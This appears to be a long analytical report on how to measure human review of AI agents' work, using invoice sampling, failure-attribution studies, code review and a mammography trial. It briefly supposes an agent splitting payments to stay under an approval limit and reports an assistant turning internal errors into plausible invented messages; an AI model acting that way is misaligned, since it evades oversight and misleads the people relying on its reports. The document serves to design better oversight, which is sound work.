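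ProPublica reported that, according to internal spreadsheets, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described the work as "click and submit" and said 50 claims took 10 seconds, as quoted in *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, an article in the trade publication Becker's.

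Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system, PXDX, to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that PXDX lets it automatically approve claims with the correct diagnosis codes. Asked whether PXDX lets doctors reject claims without examining them, Cigna said that description was "incorrect", according to Rucker and colleagues.

If each batch held 50 claims, the doctors made about 6,000 submissions to deny 300,000 claims. Every denial had a doctor's sign-off, so an analyst who counts sign-offs gets 100 percent coverage. But at an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, the doctors spent only 100 hours on all 300,000. If it takes two minutes to read a patient's file, they had time to read about 3,000 files, or 1 percent. The average could mean that they glanced at every claim, or that they read one in a hundred properly and the rest not at all.

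Approving items in a batch can be reasonable if they are alike. A doctor who has examined the rule "deny this test for this diagnosis" may see little point in applying it by hand 50 times. She has then reviewed one decision, the rule, which settles 50 outcomes. Whether that review is enough depends on how often a patient's file contains a reason to make an exception, which she can find only by opening the file.

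WISeR requires a medical review to confirm that each refused request fails Medicare's criteria, so signing off on 50 unopened files would probably break its rules. But if the contractor's records held only the outcome and the clinician's name, they would look the same whether or not the clinician had read the files. Recording which files the clinician opened, and for how long, would help an auditor tell the difference.

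### Where one transaction ends

Transactions are easier to count than decisions because each one leaves a record with a date and an amount. But the payer, which can be an AI agent, also decides how to divide the spending into transactions.

In the invoice example, a person must approve any payment above $10,000. If the agent paid each $41,000 invoice in five instalments of $8,200, none would need approval. The company would make 1,400 payments instead of 1,000, and coverage by value would drop from 82 percent to zero, although each supplier would receive the same amount. Combining payments has the opposite effect. If the agent paid 20 small invoices from one supplier with a single transfer of $20,000, a person would have to approve it, and that approval could be counted as a review of one payment or of 20 invoices.

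Corrections cause a similar problem. Suppose the agent sends $41,000 to the wrong account, gets it back and pays again. An analyst can count three transactions worth $123,000 in total or one worth $41,000. Adding the refund as a negative amount would cancel out one of the payments and leave a total of $41,000, so the method described in *Monetary unit sampling*, a help page for the audit software HighBond, uses absolute values. A refund then counts as much as a payment of the same size.

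### Sampling by the dollar

An approval limit leaves every payment below it with no chance of review, and anyone who knows the limit can avoid review by staying under it. Monetary-unit sampling, a form of value-weighted selection, avoids this by giving every dollar the same chance of selection. The Irish audit regulator IAASA covers value-weighted selection in an appendix to *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530, Audit Sampling* (2022).

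The auditor lists the payments and keeps a running total of their value. She chooses an interval, say $25,000, and a random starting point within the first interval. Beginning with that dollar, she selects every 25,000th dollar and examines the payment that contains it. Suppose the starting point is dollar 7,300 and the month opens with a $1,000 invoice, a $41,000 invoice and then a run of $1,000 invoices. The large invoice covers dollars 1,001 to 42,000, so it contains the first two selected dollars, 7,300 and 32,300. The third, dollar 57,300, falls in the sixteenth invoice after it.

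A payment as large as the interval or larger cannot fit between two selected dollars, so the auditor always examines it. A smaller payment of v dollars contains a selected dollar for exactly v of the 25,000 possible starting points. This gives

**chance of selection = the smaller of 1 and (value ÷ interval)**

With an interval of $25,000, the auditor selects every $41,000 invoice, and each $1,000 invoice has a 4 percent chance (1,000 ÷ 25,000) of being selected. She can expect to examine all 100 large invoices and about 36 of the 900 small ones. The 200 dollars selected from the $5 million fall in only about 136 invoices because many of the large ones contain two selected dollars.

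The length of the interval determines how much work there is and how it divides between large and small invoices:

| Interval | Large invoices examined | Small invoices examined | Share of invoices | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 100 | 90 | 19% | 84% |
| $25,000 | 100 | 36 | 14% | 83% |
| $50,000 | 82 | 18 | 10% | 68% |

With the $50,000 interval, the auditor examines about 100 invoices, as many as the finance office reviews under its approval limit. The auditor's reviews cover 68 percent of the total value, compared with 82 percent for the finance office, because 18 of the auditor's reviews go to small invoices.

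In return, the company can use those reviews to learn about the invoices that nobody examined. With the $25,000 interval, each small invoice had a one in 25 chance of selection, so each one in the sample represents 25 small invoices. If one of the 36 was a payment that the company should never have made, the best estimate would be 25 such payments, worth $25,000 in all. An estimate based on one case is very rough, but the approval limit provides no estimate for small invoices.

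Auditors usually examine payments after the money has gone, when it is too late to reject them. The company could use the method for review by applying it as payments arise and holding each payment that contains a selected dollar until a person has checked it. It can do this before it knows the month's total, because neither the interval nor the starting point depends on that total.

### What sampling by the dollar misses

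The chance of selection depends on the recorded amount, which may itself be wrong. If the agent misreads a supplier's bill for $41,000 and pays $1,000, the bill's chance of selection falls from 100 to 4 percent. If the agent loses the bill and pays nothing, the chance is zero. An online auditing guide, Ciferi's *What is monetary unit sampling?*, therefore describes the method as suitable only for finding overstated amounts. To find missing payments, the auditor has to start from a different list, such as the suppliers' statements or the company's delivery records.

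The method is also weak at finding small, scattered errors. Suppose ten of the $1,000 invoices are fakes. Together they cost the company $10,000, but there is about a 66 percent chance that none is in the sample. If the company instead lost $10,000 through a single overcharge on a large invoice, the auditor would be certain to examine that invoice. With 100 fakes, she would probably find about four and realise that something was wrong.

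Errors in smaller payments are even harder to catch. If an agent wrongly paid $40 to each of 1,000 people, the errors would total $40,000, nearly as much as one large invoice. Each payment would have a 0.16 percent chance of selection, and the auditor would have about a 20 percent chance of seeing none of them.

A denied insurance claim results in a payment of zero, so an auditor who samples the insurer's payments by the dollar will never select it, however expensive the treatment was. Under WISeR's rule, by contrast, clinicians review every denial but no automatic approvals. An insurer could check both kinds of decision by having clinicians review every denial and sampling the approved claims by value.

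## In which unit do errors become visible to a reviewer?

Sampling by the dollar determines which payments a person opens, but she can open a wrong payment and see nothing wrong with it. The share of errors that review catches therefore has two factors:

**share caught = share reached × chance of noticing an error once reached**

A reviewer can catch an error only if she looks at the item that contains it. Review coverage is at best an estimate of the share of errors that reviewers could catch, and it is accurate only if errors are spread evenly across the unit being counted. In the invoice example, the staff look at 100 of the 1,000 invoices, all of them large. If the agent makes mistakes at a steady rate per token, those invoices contain 55 percent of its mistakes. The share is 28 percent if the rate is steady per action and 10 percent if it is steady per decision. The company can't tell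 which figure applies until it knows how its agent's mistakes arise.

The choice of unit also changes both the share of mistakes that reviewers reach and the share of those that they notice. Suppose the agent made 100 mistakes in the month, 55 of them in large invoices. Only ten showed in the memos that the staff read, and the staff noticed six. If the unit is the task, the staff reached 55 percent of the mistakes and noticed 11 percent of those. If the unit is the text they read, they reached 10 percent and noticed 60 percent of those. They caught six mistakes either way, so a company that switches to a larger unit raises its measured coverage without catching more mistakes.

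### Tokens and reasoning sentences

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. For *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how uncertain a small model, Qwen3-8B, was at each of more than a million tokens while it worked on competition mathematics. Their measure was entropy:

H = −Σ p × log p

Here p is the probability of one possible token, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Entropy is zero when the model is certain, and about 0.67 when it is choosing between two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40%. About half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, meaning the model was almost certain, while a fifth were above 0.672. The most uncertain tokens were often words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose", which can change the direction of the reasoning.

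Wang and colleagues then trained models by rewarding correct answers. For the smallest model, learning from only the most uncertain fifth of the tokens worked about as well as learning from all of them, and for two larger models it worked better.

A person who read only the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy might not catch most of the errors. High entropy marks the places where the model could plausibly have written something else, and errors don't necessarily occur there. An agent that copies a bill for $41,000 as $1,000 may assign a probability near 1 to every digit. Reviewers also don't normally see these probabilities, and a text with four fifths of its words missing is unreadable.

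Sentences are easier to judge than tokens. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 solutions that a 14-billion-parameter model wrote to ten hard mathematics questions. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. To measure how much a sentence affected the answer, the researchers had the model continue from that point 100 times with the sentence and 100 times without it. They then compared the final answers, counting only those reruns without the sentence in which the model wrote a replacement with a different meaning. Sentences that set out a plan, or expressed doubt and backtracked, changed the answers more than sentences that recalled facts or calculated.

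When the researchers instead measured importance by cutting the model off after each sentence and making it answer at once, calculations shifted the answer most. The two results are compatible, because a calculation can supply the answer even if an earlier plan had already made that calculation inevitable.

One of the questions asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began by reasoning that five digits at four binary digits each make 20. The multiplication is right, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits, so the answer is 19. A reviewer would find no error by checking each calculation separately, but could find the mistake by questioning the plan.

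That is a reason to read plans early and carefully, though the evidence comes from a few solutions by one small model. The evidence also concerns influence, which can be good or bad. A sentence in which the model corrects itself has a large effect on the answer, so a reviewer who started with the influential sentences might spend much of her time on ones that had helped.

### False claims and flawed reports

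A claim is a statement that a person can check, such as a date or a price. Suppose that 2 percent of the claims an AI makes are false, and that each is false independently of the others. The chance that a report with 50 claims contains at least one false claim is

1 − 0.98^50 = 64 percent

If 2 percent of an AI's claims are false and the errors are independent, a report with ten claims has an 18 percent chance of containing at least one false claim, and a report with 200 claims has a 98 percent chance. A seller could accurately say that 98 percent of the AI's claims are correct, while a dissatisfied customer could accurately say that nearly two thirds of its 50-claim reports contain a false one.

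False claims often share a cause, so they affect fewer reports than independent errors would. If an AI misreads a source, for example, it may get five claims wrong. At a 2 percent error rate, a 50-claim report has one false claim on average, but if false claims always come in fives, only 20 percent of reports contain any. Comparing the error rate per claim with the share of flawed reports roughly shows how much the errors cluster.

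Suppose a reviewer checks ten randomly chosen claims in every report and always recognises a false one. She checks 20 percent of the false claims. If errors are independent, she finds a false claim in 18 percent of the reports and misses the errors in about 70 percent of the flawed reports. Her organisation could still report that she reviews 100 percent of its documents.

One advantage of using claims as the unit is that a person can often settle whether a claim is true, though she usually needs the source to do so. A wrong date looks like a right one, so a reader who has only the report may read all 50 claims and have almost no chance of noticing the false one. If she checks ten claims against their sources, she encounters fewer errors but can recognise nearly all of them.

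### Finding the step that went wrong

The best measurements of how well people and AI systems locate errors come from studies of failed agent tasks. Researchers collect a log of everything an agent, or a team of agents, did during the task and ask which step caused the failure. A step is one recorded action or message.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the cause of a failure as the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have led to success. Three experts spent about 84 hours finding this mistake in 184 logs, or about 27 minutes per log, and were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their first answers. The best automated method for identifying the responsible agent was right in 53.5 percent of cases, but the best for identifying the exact step was right in only 14.2 percent.

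Later methods do better, though still poorly on failures that arose naturally:

| Study | Failed runs | How the errors arose | Responsible agent found | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yin and colleagues | 184 | Naturally | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Seeing the Whole Elephant* | 220 | Naturally | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), *LongRCA Bench* | 1,140 | Naturally | 51.1% | 24.1% |
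| Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), *RecordRoute* | 218 | Naturally | Not tested | 27.1% |
| Duan and colleagues | 6,257 | Researchers planted them | 85.1% | 90.9% |

The logs, models and rules differ between rows, so the rows are not a ranking. But in every study that measured both on natural failures, identifying the agent at fault was much easier than identifying the faulty step, partly because a log has fewer agents than steps. Always guessing the agent most often at fault for that kind of task would have been right in 40 percent of the 1,140 runs.

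The last two rows use the same method, which found 91 percent of planted errors but 27 percent of natural ones, a reason for caution about tests with planted errors. Some of the drop probably comes from length, since the logs with planted errors averaged six records and those with natural errors averaged 27. A random guess found the step in about 31 percent of the planted cases and 9 percent of the natural ones, so the method did roughly three times as well as guessing in both. The planted errors may also have looked different from ordinary text. When Duan and colleagues hid the content words, the method still found 87 percent of the planted errors, which suggests that it partly relied on their form rather than on what was wrong.

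People often disagree about the step too. Zhang, Feng and colleagues had 22 computer science graduate students read long logs, some of which went to more than one student. Pairs of students chose the same step in 40 percent of comparisons and steps more than 20 apart in 38 percent.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that many failures have no single cause. Three experts were asked to mark every faulty step in 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, 16 percent were marked by all three, 28 percent by two, and 56 percent by only one. One expert might expect the agent to search the web first, for example, while another would accept an agent that starts by writing code. If several answers are reasonable, an answer key with one step per failure understates how well models find faulty steps. When the models were given several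 attempts, their rankings of suspicious steps matched the experts' much better than chance.

The same figures give a rough idea of how much one reviewer notices. On average, one expert marked about 53 percent of the steps that at least one of the three had marked, and two experts together marked about 81 percent. Some of those marks may be mistaken, and all three experts may have missed other faults, so 53 percent is not a detection rate. But the figures do suggest that a second reader adds a lot even when the first has read every step.

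The experts took about 31 minutes to read a log of 33 steps. At that pace, a log of 156 steps, the average length in the *LongRCA Bench* collection, would take nearly two and a half hours.

Models can do part of this work, but their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because they may share a blind spot. For *ReCast* (2026), three leading models each looked for the root cause in 1,496 failed runs, and all the models that gave a valid answer agreed in 766 (51 percent). *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose results a person can check more easily. The system writes rules that the run should obey, tests each step against them, and logs violations with the evidence. On average, it located the critical step 75 percent better than earlier methods, in relative terms.

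All of these people and models were told that the run had failed, and sometimes they were also given the correct answer. A person reviewing an agent's work ordinarily has neither piece of information. Withholding the correct answer lowered step accuracy from 30 to 26 percent in Chen and colleagues' tests. Not knowing whether there is an error would presumably make the job harder still.

### Why a single step can look fine

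A travel-planning run in Zhang, Feng and colleagues' collection shows how an error can persist through several checks. An agent recorded nightly hotel prices as totals for a two-night stay, and later steps reused the figure. Another check corrected the budget for food and activities but not the hotel total, so the final plan was wrong.

A person who approved the original step would have seen a plausible hotel and price. To notice the mistake, she needed to know that the source listed prices per night. Someone comparing the final itinerary with the hotel's rates would have had both facts in front of her, but would then have had to work backwards to find the cause.

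Chen and colleagues' best method for reading logs found the responsible step in 30 percent of cases when it had the agents' full instructions and inputs, but in 17 percent when it had only the agents' outputs and no description of the system. They also judged that in at least 21 percent of the 184 earlier cases, a developer could not reliably locate the fault from the outputs alone. People reviewing permission prompts may have similar difficulty if the prompts show the proposed action but not the document that the agent misread.

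A reviewer can have several chances to notice an early error, because later steps repeat it. Suppose a wrong price appears in ten steps and a person reviews 10 percent of all steps at random. She has a 10 percent chance of reviewing the step where the error began, but about a 65 percent chance of reviewing at least one of the ten. If she can recognise the wrong price wherever it appears, she doesn't need to see the step where it began. However, she may correct only the copy she sees and leave the other nine.

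A reviewer who notices an error late may be able to save less of the work. In the *LongRCA Bench* runs, a median of 48 further steps followed the root error, and in 28 percent of runs more than 100 did. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,794 runs by coding agents and found that failures typically began within the first few steps and often stayed hidden until the agent could no longer recover. A person who reviewed only the last few steps would have the least time to change the result, even though those steps would show it best.

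Researchers also disagree about which step to assign an error to when a later check should have caught it. Suppose an agent invents a fact at step 5 and a fact-checking agent passes it at step 7. Zhang, Yin and colleagues assign the error to step 5, because correcting that step would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues assign it to step 7, because the system could still recover until then. If we extend Chen and colleagues' rule to human reviewers, an error that a reviewer misses counts as a fault in the review. An organisation that used this rule would find more of its errors at the steps people had reviewed, simply because someone was responsible for stopping them there.

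### Reading the whole document

Some errors are visible only when a reviewer compares one part of a work with another. A translator can render a company's name one way in the opening sentence and another way ten lines later. Each sentence is acceptable on its own, but a reader of the whole article may think there are two companies. In 2018, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk compared human and machine translations of Chinese news in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* Professional translators favored the human versions more strongly when they judged whole documents than when they judged single sentences. Translation systems have changed a lot since then, but a reviewer who sees one sentence at a time still cannot notice an inconsistency between two sentences.

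Reviewers can miss errors even when they have the whole document. In a study by Biro and colleagues (2025), primary care doctors handled AI-drafted replies to patients in a simulated inbox. The researchers had planted errors in a few of the drafts. Doctors handled every draft, so coverage by document was 100 percent, yet they missed most of the errors and sent some of the faulty drafts unchanged. Planted errors can be easier to find than natural ones, as they were for the automated method above, but that may not hold for doctors.

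Difficult material makes errors easier to miss. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision. The developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, but labelling the revision as human or AI work made no clear difference. If the same holds for longer and harder AI output, people will catch a smaller share of the errors even when they review the same share of the work.

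Reviewers believe they are more careful with AI's code. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 software practitioners, and 61 percent said they demand more evidence before approving AI-written changes. 44 percent said they would block an AI-written change if they were still uncertain about it, compared with 19 percent for a human-written one. However, the survey relied on self-reports and didn't test whether respondents caught more errors.

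They also said they rely less on tests when the author is an AI, and there is some reason to do so. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines 1,030 runs by coding agents on security-related tasks and confirms 170 silent failures, in which the code passed its tests but kept a security fault. That is about one run in six, though the share would probably differ for ordinary programming. Even if automated tests run on every change, they can't detect a fault that nobody wrote a test for, and a reviewer who looks at the test results instead of the code will miss it too.

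Using the finished product can reveal errors that tests miss. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, tracked a personal-assistant system for eight weeks. The system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 other checks, and most of them kept showing no problems while things were going wrong. People caught about 70 percent of the silent failures by looking at the output as a user would see it. Wu considered the failures most dangerous when the language model turned an internal error into a fluent, plausible message, so the user received an invented account instead of a warning.

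Wu's 70 percent is a share of the failures that somebody eventually found. If people overlooked another 20 failures, the denominator omits them. The flat revert rates in He et al. have the same weakness. An independent check of a random sample could estimate how many errors remain, provided the checkers notice more than the original reviewers did.

### A few files with most of the faults

Software reviewers can often reach a larger share of errors by choosing the right files, because faults in human-written programs tend to cluster in a minority of files. In 2005, Ostrand, Weyuker and Bell used the size and history of files in large commercial systems to predict which would have faults in the next release. The 20% of files they ranked highest contained most of the faults found later.

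Suppose 20 percent of the files hold 80 percent of the faults, and a reviewer notices half of the faults in the files she reads. She catches 40 percent of all faults if she reads those files, but only 10 percent on average if she reads a random 20 percent of the files. Coverage by file is 20 percent in both cases.

Counting lines instead of files would remove part of the difference, since long files contain more faults partly because they contain more code. If the fault-prone fifth of the files holds 60 percent of the lines, a reviewer who reads those files covers 20 percent of the files but 60 percent of the lines, which is much closer to the 80 percent of faults she reaches.

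The same kinds of files may not be the risky ones in a program written by an AI. Predictions of faults in human-written code draw on its history, including how often people have changed a file and how many faults they have already found in it. A program that an agent wrote yesterday has no such history. An agent can also repeat one bad pattern in every file it writes, which would spread the faults across the program.

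### One fault in hundreds of tasks

Thousands of copies of an agent may run on the same model with the same instructions, so a fault in either can recur whenever the same situation comes up. This repetition changes how much a person has to read. Suppose 200 of 1,000 tasks contain an error, and a reviewer reads some tasks at random and notices every error in them.

| Tasks read | Errors found if all 200 are unrelated | Chance of exposing one fault that causes all 200 |
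|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 67% |
| 10 | 2 | 89% |
| 20 | 4 | 99% |
| 500 | 100 | almost 100% |

The error rate and the coverage are the same in both columns. If the errors are unrelated, a reviewer who reads ten tasks, or 1 percent of the total, catches 1 percent of the errors. Reading the same ten tasks gives the reviewer an 89 percent chance of finding a shared fault, after which the company can search for the other cases and correct the cause.

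When an error is common but hard to see, reviewers are more likely to catch it by reading a few invoices in full than by checking one action in each of many. The staff in the invoice example could use 100 approvals on the payment in each of 100 large invoices, or on all 20 actions in each of five small ones. Suppose the agent applies the wrong tax rule in half of all invoices, and the error shows in its calculations but not in the memo. Approving the 100 payments would never expose it, but reading five randomly chosen small invoices from start to finish would have a 97 percent chance of including an affected one. If the agent instead proposed once to pay the wrong supplier $41,000, and the memo named that supplier, only the 100 payment approvals would give the staff a chance to stop it.

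Some developers already look for common faults in this way. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a method by Gergely Orosz and Hamel Husain in which people read at least 100 records of an AI system's work and note the first thing that went wrong in each. They sort their notes into five to ten themes and start with the most frequent. By the arithmetic behind the comprehension audits, 100 random records have a 63 percent chance of including a fault that affects one run in a hundred, and about a 10 percent chance for a fault that affects one in a thousand.

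Wu's records suggest that repeated errors aren't always discovered quickly. In one broad pattern, which appeared at least 28 times in eight weeks, the signal of an error never reached a person in a form they could act on. The cases had different technical causes, so fixing one did not fix the rest, and someone had to recognise what they had in common.

The chance of exposing a repeated fault also depends on who is reading. If a reviewer has an independent 50 percent chance of noticing the fault in each affected case, reading 20 tasks in the example above gives her an 88 percent chance of finding it. But noticing often depends on knowledge. A reviewer who doesn't know the tax rule will miss the same error in the 20th invoice as in the first. If half of a company's reviewers know the rule, one reviewer picked at random has at most a 50 percent chance of exposing the fault, however many invoices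 she reads. Dividing the invoices between two independently chosen reviewers could raise that limit to 75 percent without increasing coverage.

When errors are rare and unrelated, understanding one doesn't help a reviewer find the others. If ten of 1,000 tasks each contain a different mistake, a person who reads 100 tasks at random will encounter one mistake on average. To encounter nine, she would have to read about 900 tasks, unless something marks the risky ones in advance.

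## Which unit follows the consequences of errors?

If reviewers can't catch every error, it matters which ones they miss. A payment to a fraudster and a train ticket charged to the wrong budget each count as one error, but they cost very different amounts.

### Fifty errors in a month of invoices

Suppose the agent in the invoice example makes 50 errors in the month. As before, a person reads a one-page memo about each of the 100 large invoices and nobody looks at the 900 small ones.

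| Error | Number | Cost of each | Total loss | In a task that a person touched? | Visible in the memo? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small invoice charged to the wrong budget | 24 | $50 | $1,200 | No | No |
| Small invoice that the company had already paid | 20 | $1,000 | $20,000 | No | No |
| Large invoice with an overcharge | 5 | $2,000 | $10,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Large invoice with an altered bank account | 1 | $41,000 | $41,000 | Yes | No |
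| **All errors** | **50** | | **$72,200** | **$51,000 (71%)** | **$10,000 (14%)** |

The memo compares the billed price with the agreed price, so the reviewer can see the overcharges. It names the supplier but leaves out the account number, so the reviewer can't see that a fraudster has changed it.

The company reviews 82 percent of the money it pays out, but its reviewer could have seen only 14 percent of the loss. If she noticed three of the five overcharges, she would save the company $6,000, or 8 percent of the loss.

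The share falls from 82 to 71 percent because the company loses about 2.4 cents per dollar on small invoices and 1.2 cents on large ones. The share falls again, from 71 to 14 percent, because the memo doesn't warn that the account has changed since the last payment. Adding that warning would make 71 percent of the loss visible, and coverage by value would still be 82 percent.

A single invoice accounts for most of the loss. Without the altered account, 32 percent of the loss would lie in touched tasks, and all of that would be visible. One month's losses are therefore a poor guide to where people should look next month. A better guide is the loss that a review can be expected to prevent:

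**expected saving = chance of an error × its cost × chance of noticing it × share of the loss still preventable**

If this month's error rates are typical and reviewers catch 60 percent of the errors they could see, all before payment, reading one large invoice's memo saves an average of 5% × $2,000 × 60%, or $60. Checking a small invoice against earlier payments saves about $13. Adding the account warning to the memo would save another $246 per large invoice. Staff review the right invoices because of the approval limit, but they can't see the most expensive error in the memo.

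### Why averages fail for rare harms

In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls, about 27 percent (roughly 270,000) showed no sign of a person's involvement and 0.8 percent (roughly 8,000) appeared irreversible. These shares don't measure how much the two groups overlap, so anywhere from none to all of the calls that appeared irreversible could also be in the first group.

If people review a share c of all actions, and a share q of all actions are irreversible, then the share of irreversible actions they review is at least

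1 − (1 − c) ÷ q

or zero if that is negative. With q at 0.8 percent, overall coverage has to be extremely high before it guarantees anything:

| Coverage of all actions | Guaranteed coverage of irreversible actions |
|---|---|
| 73% | 0% |
| 99% | 0% |
| 99.5% | 38% |
| 99.9% | 88% |

The average also barely moves when review of the rare group changes. If a company went from reviewing every irreversible action to reviewing none, its overall coverage would drop by only 0.8 percentage points, and reviewing a few more routine file edits could hide the drop.

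Anthropic cautions that its reassuring averages can obscure the riskiest deployments. A company can avoid this problem by reporting coverage of irreversible actions separately, but it also needs some measure of how much harm an action could do. A birthday greeting sent to a customer can't be recalled, but it is unlikely to do harm. A deleted database may be recoverable from a backup, but only after a day of lost sales.

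### Weighting by exposure

Online platforms face a similar problem with harmful posts, since a post that a million people see can do more damage than one that nobody opens. YouTube publishes a "violative view rate", the share of video views that go to videos breaking its rules. Meta publishes a similar measure, called "prevalence", for several kinds of harmful content. Both companies estimate these shares from samples that reviewers check.

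These figures describe the harmful content that people saw, but the same weights can also apply to review coverage. Suppose an AI writes 99 emails, each to one customer, and one help page that 900 customers read. A person who checks only the help page reviews 1 percent of the documents but 90 percent of what customers read.

Coverage also depends on when she checks the page. If 800 customers read it before her check, her review can protect only the last 100. If only readings after the check count as reviewed, coverage is 10 percent.

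Views are easy to count but don't measure how much an error harms each reader. A wrong opening time on a page with 900 readers may do less harm than a wrong medicine dose in an email to one person. A company that wants to review a page before publishing it also has to predict its views, perhaps from the traffic to similar pages.

### Weighting by severity class

Aviation uses a different method. DO-178C, a standard that regulators accept for software on aircraft, sorts software by the worst effect its failure could have. The more serious the effect, the more thoroughly tests must exercise the code:

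| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as a crash | Every statement, both outcomes of every decision, and the separate effect of each condition in a decision |
| B | Hazardous | Every statement and both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No coverage of the code required |
| E | No effect on safety | No coverage of the code required |

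Suppose a program pays a bill if it matches an order and either the amount is below a limit or a person has approved it. Level C requires the tests to run the payment statement, so one test in which the program pays is enough. Level B needs a second test, in which the program refuses to pay. Level A needs at least four tests in total, to show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome on its own.

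Suppose the check for a matching order is broken and always returns yes. The two tests at level B could both use bills that match an order, so both would pass. Level A requires a test with a bill that matches no order, and the program would reveal the fault by paying that bill.

DO-178C divides dangerous items into finer units and requires tests to cover all of them, rather than multiplying the items by a large weight. The standard concerns automated tests, but a company could apply the same principle to human review. The invoice company could have someone phone the supplier about every new or changed bank account, read the memo for every other large payment, and check a random sample of budget codes. The $41,000 error would then fall into the class with the strictest review.

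A company that reports each class separately also can't make up for neglecting one by reviewing more of another. In a weighted average, enough reviewed budget codes could offset an unreviewed account change. If account changes have their own figure, a reviewed share below 100 percent is easy to see.

### Weighting by predicted risk

The best evidence for letting an AI decide how much human review each item gets comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every scan. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard method or to AI-supported screening.

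In the AI group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for risk of cancer. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more.

The trial's main test was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, give those results, shown here in the last two rows:

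| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Scans assigned to two readers | about 8% | nearly 100% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of known cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings in the AI group and found 29 percent more cancers per woman screened, with almost the same number of false alarms. Yet coverage fell from nearly 100 percent to 8 percent when measured by the share of scans that two people read.

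The scans that received second readings contained most of the detected cancers. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, scans that scored 10 made up 7 percent of all scans and contained 85 percent of the cancers that screening found.

The interval cancers are the errors that came to light later. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening would not raise their rate by more than 20 percent, and it did. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI-supported screening, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so chance could explain the difference. Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports the 12 percent as a reduction, which goes further than the trial's evidence.

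The rise in the share of known cancers found, from 73.8 to 80.5 percent, may also overstate the benefit of AI. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers afterwards (about 82, compared with 93 in the other group). Some of the other 65 might have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused illness. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, that the trial's three published analyses did not measure overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have done harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

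The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from sending second readers to the riskiest scans, because the AI also helped radiologists spot tumours. Separating the two effects would take a third group, in which readers were allocated the same way but didn't see the AI's marks or scores. Every scan had at least one human reader, so MASAI supports dropping many second readings but doesn't show that an AI can safely choose which items nobody reads.

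### Whether reviewers already look harder at risky code

Reviewers may already adjust their effort to the stakes without a formal score. Security work is a good test of this, because a small fault in a login check can expose a whole system. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, examined the same 33,596 agent-written pull requests as Duma and colleagues. They searched the titles and descriptions for security terms, read the matches, and confirmed 1,293 as security-related.

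| Agent-written pull requests | Security-related | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Number closed | 1,130 | 30,154 |
| Average comments | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Average lines added or deleted | 5,301 | 1,556 |
| Comments per thousand lines | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Median time until closed | 3.9 hours | 7 minutes |
| Share merged | 61.5% | 77.3% |

Siddiq and colleagues conclude that people scrutinise security changes more closely than other changes. Security pull requests got two and a half times as many comments as others, but they were more than three times as long. Dividing average comments by average lines gives them about a quarter fewer comments per line. The comments are also weak evidence of human attention, since Duma and colleagues found that people wrote only 28 percent of the review comments in this collection.

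The difference in time is misleading as well. OpenAI's Codex opened about two thirds of all the pull requests. Its pull requests typically closed within minutes, and only 1.3 percent of them were security-related, so the "other" column consists mostly of quick Codex changes. Overall, the median security change stayed open about 36 times as long as the median other change, but the ratio was only between 1.2 and 3.5 among changes by the same agent.

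Size explains much of the remaining difference. Siddiq and colleagues split the pull requests into three groups by description length. In the two groups with shorter descriptions, security changes and other changes both closed within minutes and merged at about the same rate. In the group with the longest descriptions, security changes stayed open longer than other changes, with a median of 16.5 hours against 5.7, and merged less often, at 53 percent against 60.

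There is some sign of extra caution about large security changes, but little about small ones. Even a one-line change can do harm, for example by letting anyone log in.

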